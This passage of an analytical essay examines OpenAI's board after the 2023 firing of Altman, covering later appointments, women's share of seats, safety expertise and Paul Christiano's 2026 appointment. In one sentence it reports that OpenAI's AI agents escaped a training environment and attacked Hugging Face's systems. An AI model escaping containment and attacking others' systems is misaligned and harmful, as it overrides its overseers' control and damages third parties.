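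Nadella testified that he hadn't suggested any safety experts because he hadn't thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing. WilmerHale's finding that the firing was not about product safety gives him some support. Emmett Shear, who did care about safety, thought the agreement was the path that "maximized safety" (Gordon, 2023, *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO*). He may have been right if the alternative was for OpenAI's researchers to move to Microsoft. But a board needs to know about more than the cause of the last crisis, and the directors were still responsible for a mission that depended on safety.

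### Who joined the board later

The interim period ended on 8 March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) announced three new directors, all women. Gerut wrote that the appointments could be seen as a response to the criticism. The appointments and Altman's return brought the board to seven members, 43 per cent of whom were women, compared with 33 per cent on the board that had fired Altman.

Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo had far more experience of running large organisations than Toner or McCauley, but OpenAI's biographies of them mention no work on AI safety. Nadella had suggested Desmond-Hellmann in the text messages of 21 November, before the deal was public, so the company was not simply reacting to its critics.

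The table compares each appointment with the objections raised in late 2023, including Lenkov's complaints that the board needed legal and cybersecurity knowledge and "perspectives from other parts of the world".

| Joined | Director | Background | Objection it helped to meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Physician; former head of the Gates Foundation | No women; too little governance experience |
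| March 2024 | Nicole Seligman | Lawyer; former Sony executive | No women; no legal expertise |
| March 2024 | Fidji Simo | Head of the grocery-delivery company Instacart; formerly ran the Facebook app | No women |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | No cybersecurity expertise |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University | Too little AI and safety expertise |
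| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | No racial diversity |
| July 2026 | David Vélez | Founder of Nubank, a Latin American digital bank | Too little international experience |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince | Head of the financial company BNY | None of these |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Too little AI and safety expertise |

OpenAI appointed women first, within four months. It took nine months to appoint a director who worked on AI safety. It appointed a Black director, Ogunlesi, more than a year after Cleaver and Lee's letter, but introduced him as an expert in infrastructure and finance (OpenAI, 2025). The table lists what each director added, but not OpenAI's reasons for choosing them.

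The share of women has since fallen. Simo moved from the board to OpenAI's management as chief executive of applications, and OpenAI no longer lists her as a director. All six directors in the table who joined after March 2024 are men. By the autumn of 2026, only two of the board's eleven members (18 per cent) were women, Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman.

The three men on the interim board stayed much longer than the word "initial" suggested. Taylor, who had planned to step away, still chairs the board, and D'Angelo is still a director. Summers resigned in November 2025, after Congress released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025) describes an exchange in which the two men discussed public attitudes to allegations of sexual harassment. Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" of keeping in touch with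 Epstein. Few people could have known about the emails in 2023, so they don't prove that his critics were right about him then, though Smith's private warning that he was a risky choice looks shrewd. The next two directors appointed were both men, Vélez and Vince, whom the OpenAI Foundation chose from banking and finance.

Six of the eleven directors now come mainly from technology companies or finance: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. The others are a lawyer, a physician, a general and two AI researchers. The board has two women, but the only directors with a background in AI safety are two men. No current director is comparable to Toner, a woman on the 2023 board whom OpenAI had recruited partly for her emphasis on safety.

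### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano has the kind of experience that Campbell thought the board had lost. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human objectives from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing AI models. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs and which oversees safety across all of OpenAI.

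Christiano's fears are at least as strong as those for which the press mocked the old directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) subjectively estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

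In November 2023 OpenAI denied that any director was an effective altruist. Three years later the OpenAI Foundation recommended Christiano as someone who "takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks". TechCrunch's headline presented him as a prominent AI "doomer", so reporters have applied that kind of label to men as well as women.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, is more critical of the appointment, and says its timing looks more like a "PR move" than good governance. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general that within a year of its restructuring it would add a director who served only the nonprofit. Christiano joined about six weeks before that deadline. OpenAI was also facing an uproar because its AI agents had escaped from a training environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The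 deadline explains why OpenAI needed to add such a director by October, but not why it chose a safety researcher who had just criticised the whole industry. The uproar may explain that choice, but a director appointed for publicity can still do the job well.

A more serious limitation is how little power one director has. Christiano can vote on the foundation's board but only observe meetings of the company's board. Nine of the eleven foundation directors sit on both boards, so most of the people overseeing the business for the charity also have duties to the business. Christiano would need five colleagues to form a majority, two more than Toner needed in 2023. Buolamwini warned in 2023 that a seat was not enough for women and people of colour without "decision-making power", and the same is true of safety researchers.

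### How unusual OpenAI was

All-male boards were common among AI companies. Hinchliffe (2025), in *More than 40% of AI startups in California have zero women*, reported on a study by the office of Jennifer Siebel Newsom, the wife of California's governor, with the data company Crunchbase and the consultancy illumyn Impact. The researchers looked at more than 140 companies and analysed the boards of 102 private ones, according to illumyn Impact's *2025 Impact Report*. Fortune (2026) gave comparative figures for the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 American public companies.

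| Boards | Women's share of seats | Boards with no women |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2023, before the deal | 33% | – |
| OpenAI, interim board | 0% | – |
| OpenAI, March 2024 | 43% | – |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | 18% | – |
| California AI companies, 2025 | 15% | Over 40% |
| California AI companies with $50–99 million in funding | 9% | 62% |
| California AI companies with over $100 million in funding | 19% | 32% |
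| Russell 3000 companies, early 2026 | 29.9% | Not given |

The share of women on OpenAI's present board is therefore about average for a well-funded AI company and well below average for a public company. Before the firing and in March 2024, the board had a higher share of women than either group averages now. The all-male interim board was more unusual in OpenAI's recent history than in its industry.

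A three-person board can also easily have no women by chance. If women held 19 per cent of seats and companies filled each seat independently, 53 per cent of three-person boards would be all male (0.81^3). Even at the Russell 3000's rate, about a third would be. This is a reason to be cautious about inferring discrimination from three names, but the critics were most annoyed that OpenAI had just lost both women on its board, which the calculation does not take into account.

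Hinchliffe offers two explanations for the shortage of women on AI boards. One is that investors and founders, who are mostly men, hold most of the seats. That doesn't fit OpenAI well, because its investors had no right to seats on the nonprofit board. The other is that boards recruit from their own networks, and Altman's exchange with Microsoft is a good example. But most of the people suggested through that network were women, so a lack of contacts can't be the main reason the interim board had no women.
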